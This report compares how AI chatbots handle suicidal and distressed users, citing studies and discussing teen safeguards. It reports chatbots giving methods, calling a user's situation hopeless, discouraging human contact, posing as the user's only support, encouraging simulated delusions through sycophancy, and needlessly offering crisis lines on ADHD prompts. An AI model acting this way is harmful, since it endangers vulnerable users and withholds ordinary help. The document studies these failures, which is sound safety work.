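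The products fail in different ways. Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* says Gemini clearly told children that it was a computer and not a friend, but could give them unsafe mental health advice. Common Sense Media also says Meta AI repeatedly brought up harmful subjects from earlier chats, such as extreme weight loss. In November 2025, it reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people.

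The institute takes money from companies whose products it tests. The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest are among its funders, and Eadicicco reported a starting budget of $20 million a year. Common Sense Media also campaigned with OpenAI for a ballot measure in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) says the institute alone controls its standards and results, and that current employees and affiliates of funders cannot sit on its advisory board. Companies may correct facts in a draft but cannot approve or edit the findings.

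These protections are the institute's own rules, so outsiders have to judge them partly by results. The verdict on ChatGPT is some evidence that they work. But Anthropic also funds the institute, and Claude has the mildest rating in the table. Regardless of who paid for the ChatGPT test, its scoring is harder to check because the institute did not measure how often its reviewers agreed with each other.

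### Similar first replies, different conversations

A study by university researchers, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), gives a better view of whether developers are converging. The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

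The chatbots' first replies were nearly identical. In 99.7% of conversations, the first reply recommended outside help, and almost every referral named a specific service. California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals since January 2026, but four of the eight companies are Chinese and probably face less pressure from US courts. Similar training methods or a shared idea of good practice may therefore also have contributed.

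The chatbots diverged once the user refused help. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. The table shows six of the 17 models.

| Model | Conversations still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about the user's safety | Conversations that recommended help again after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|
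| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26% | 97% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 11% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89% | 5% | 97% |

No row is clearly the best. Repeating a hotline number ten times may drive a person away, while dropping the subject after one refusal may leave the chatbot as the person's only support. Nepal and colleagues found that the models that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as that support. Suicide prevention training for laypeople suggests asking what keeps the person from seeking help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked this.

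Nepal and colleagues also compared five pairs of older and newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newer model was less persistent in every pair, and persistence fell by about half in both OpenAI pairs. The companies still differed widely, since Claude started near zero and Gemini near ten. The OpenAI result gives some support to the idea that new models, rather than teen mode, reduced hotline referrals in the institute's tests.

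These conversations were held through a service for software developers, without the instructions and filters that a company may add to its app. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public products instead. The team, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, had an AI model play six people who were thinking about suicide or planning it, two of them teenagers. Each product held 20-turn conversations with these characters, for a total of 960 conversations across all products.

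Another model then screened the conversations for nine harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless, discouraging contact with other people or giving methods. It found at least five instances in 77% to 93% of conversations with Replika and three Character.AI characters. The figure was 83% for Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the user moved from thoughts to plans, Grok's figure rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23% to 10%.

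OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the conversations, and it might favour OpenAI's style of reply. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used, but not its scores. Even so, the gap between 10% and more than 80% is probably too large for scoring bias to explain fully.

The same company can look careful in one study and careless in the other. Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest harmful replies in the Singapore test, but in the test by Nepal and colleagues it urged outside help in only 20% of its replies after a refusal. Grok was among the worst in the Singapore test but among the most persistent in recommending help in the other, although the researchers tested different versions of it. A developer could make a good case for either chatbot if it could choose which test to publish.

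### What developers' own tests can show

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from its updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. On an automated test of such conversations, 91% of the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the first GPT-5, so the failure rate fell by about three-fifths.

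A test like this is good evidence that one version handles a particular set of cases better than another, but it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose unusually hard cases. OpenAI also wrote the standard and trained the model to meet it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that replies can get worse over a long conversation, more in some models than in others, and that some users don't use the default model.

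Later models may not keep the gains. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested several OpenAI models with prompts about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12% of the prompts, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. These prompts differ from OpenAI's, so the results don't disprove its figures, but they show that a good score for one model doesn't guarantee that the next will do as well.

Companies can remove part of the problem by testing each other's models, because the company under test no longer picks the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested from both companies except OpenAI's o3. In some cases, a model came to encourage a simulated user's delusions. The exercise was voluntary, however, and covered models rather than finished apps.

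OpenAI also answered the Youth AI Safety Institute with its own data, telling Fried that ChatGPT had shown hotline information to users under 18 more often during the test period. That could be true even if the institute is right, because total referrals can rise while fewer go to the teenagers who need them. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of the institute's 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of serious disclosures that received a referral.

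### How many teenagers the safeguards reach

Age prediction is supposed to catch teenagers who register as adults. The institute's testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds for a week, sending about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never moved the accounts to teen mode.

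OpenAI says the software deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, so the test may have ended too soon. It also says users get some extra protection during that time, though less than in teen mode. A two-week delay is still a serious gap for a teenager who opens an account during a crisis. In OpenAI's earlier internal tests, the software misjudged the age of about one user in ten. If that rate applied equally to teenagers, about one teenager in ten would get the adult version.

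Many chatbot users are younger than 13, ChatGPT's minimum age. The Youth AI Safety Institute surveyed 1,211 young Americans for *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had tried one, and even among 9-year-olds the share was above one third. Some may have used a parent's account or a product that allows younger children, such as Google's version of Gemini for under-13s.

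Alerts also require a linked parent, and a teenager can unlink at any time. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that most families get little benefit from parental controls, because people often find them confusing or never set them up. Its evidence comes mainly from social media. Even a linked teenager can get around Quiet Hours, the hours when a parent has blocked the app, by changing the device's time zone.

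These losses multiply. Suppose that ChatGPT recognizes 80% of teenagers in crisis as teenagers, that 30% of those have linked a parent, and that half of the linked cases produce a timely alert. Parents would hear about only 12 of every 100 teenagers in crisis. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why linking more families could matter more than improving age prediction. Perfect age prediction would raise the total to 15, while doubling the share of linked families would raise it to 24. A referral inside the conversation doesn't require a linked parent, which makes its reliability more important.

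### Where a teenager might go instead

A strict chatbot's test results may overstate how well it protects teenagers if some of them leave for a less strict one. Character.AI's former chief executive said that earlier safety changes had driven away much of its under-18 audience. That suggests some teenagers leave, but it doesn't show where they went or whether they were in distress.

In the Singapore results, companion apps gave crisis referrals far less often than general chatbots, with coverage of 5% compared with 83%. Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chat, so a teenager would encounter the behavior tested there only after getting past its age checks. Teenagers could also encounter similar behavior on a widely used chatbot, because Grok's results were close to those of the companion apps. Liao and colleagues cite a figure of 17.8% for Grok's share of the US chatbot market in January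 2026.

Suppose a new restriction cut the rate of seriously harmful conversations on a general chatbot from 17% (the rate for GPT-5.5) to 10% (the rate for Claude). If about 9% of distressed users then left for apps with a rate of 85%, the overall rate for distressed users would be back to about 17%. These figures come from conversations with simulated users, so they don't establish the true rates, but a small movement of users can cancel a real improvement when the gap between products is this large.

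Teenagers are most likely to leave for another chatbot over time limits and bans on romance, since a better reply to a suicidal message gives them little reason to leave. An industry norm that covers only the largest general chatbots will therefore do more to improve crisis replies than to reduce emotional dependence. California's SB 1119 reduces this problem by applying its limits on time and romance to companion services too, although its audit exemption will make it harder to check whether the smaller ones comply.
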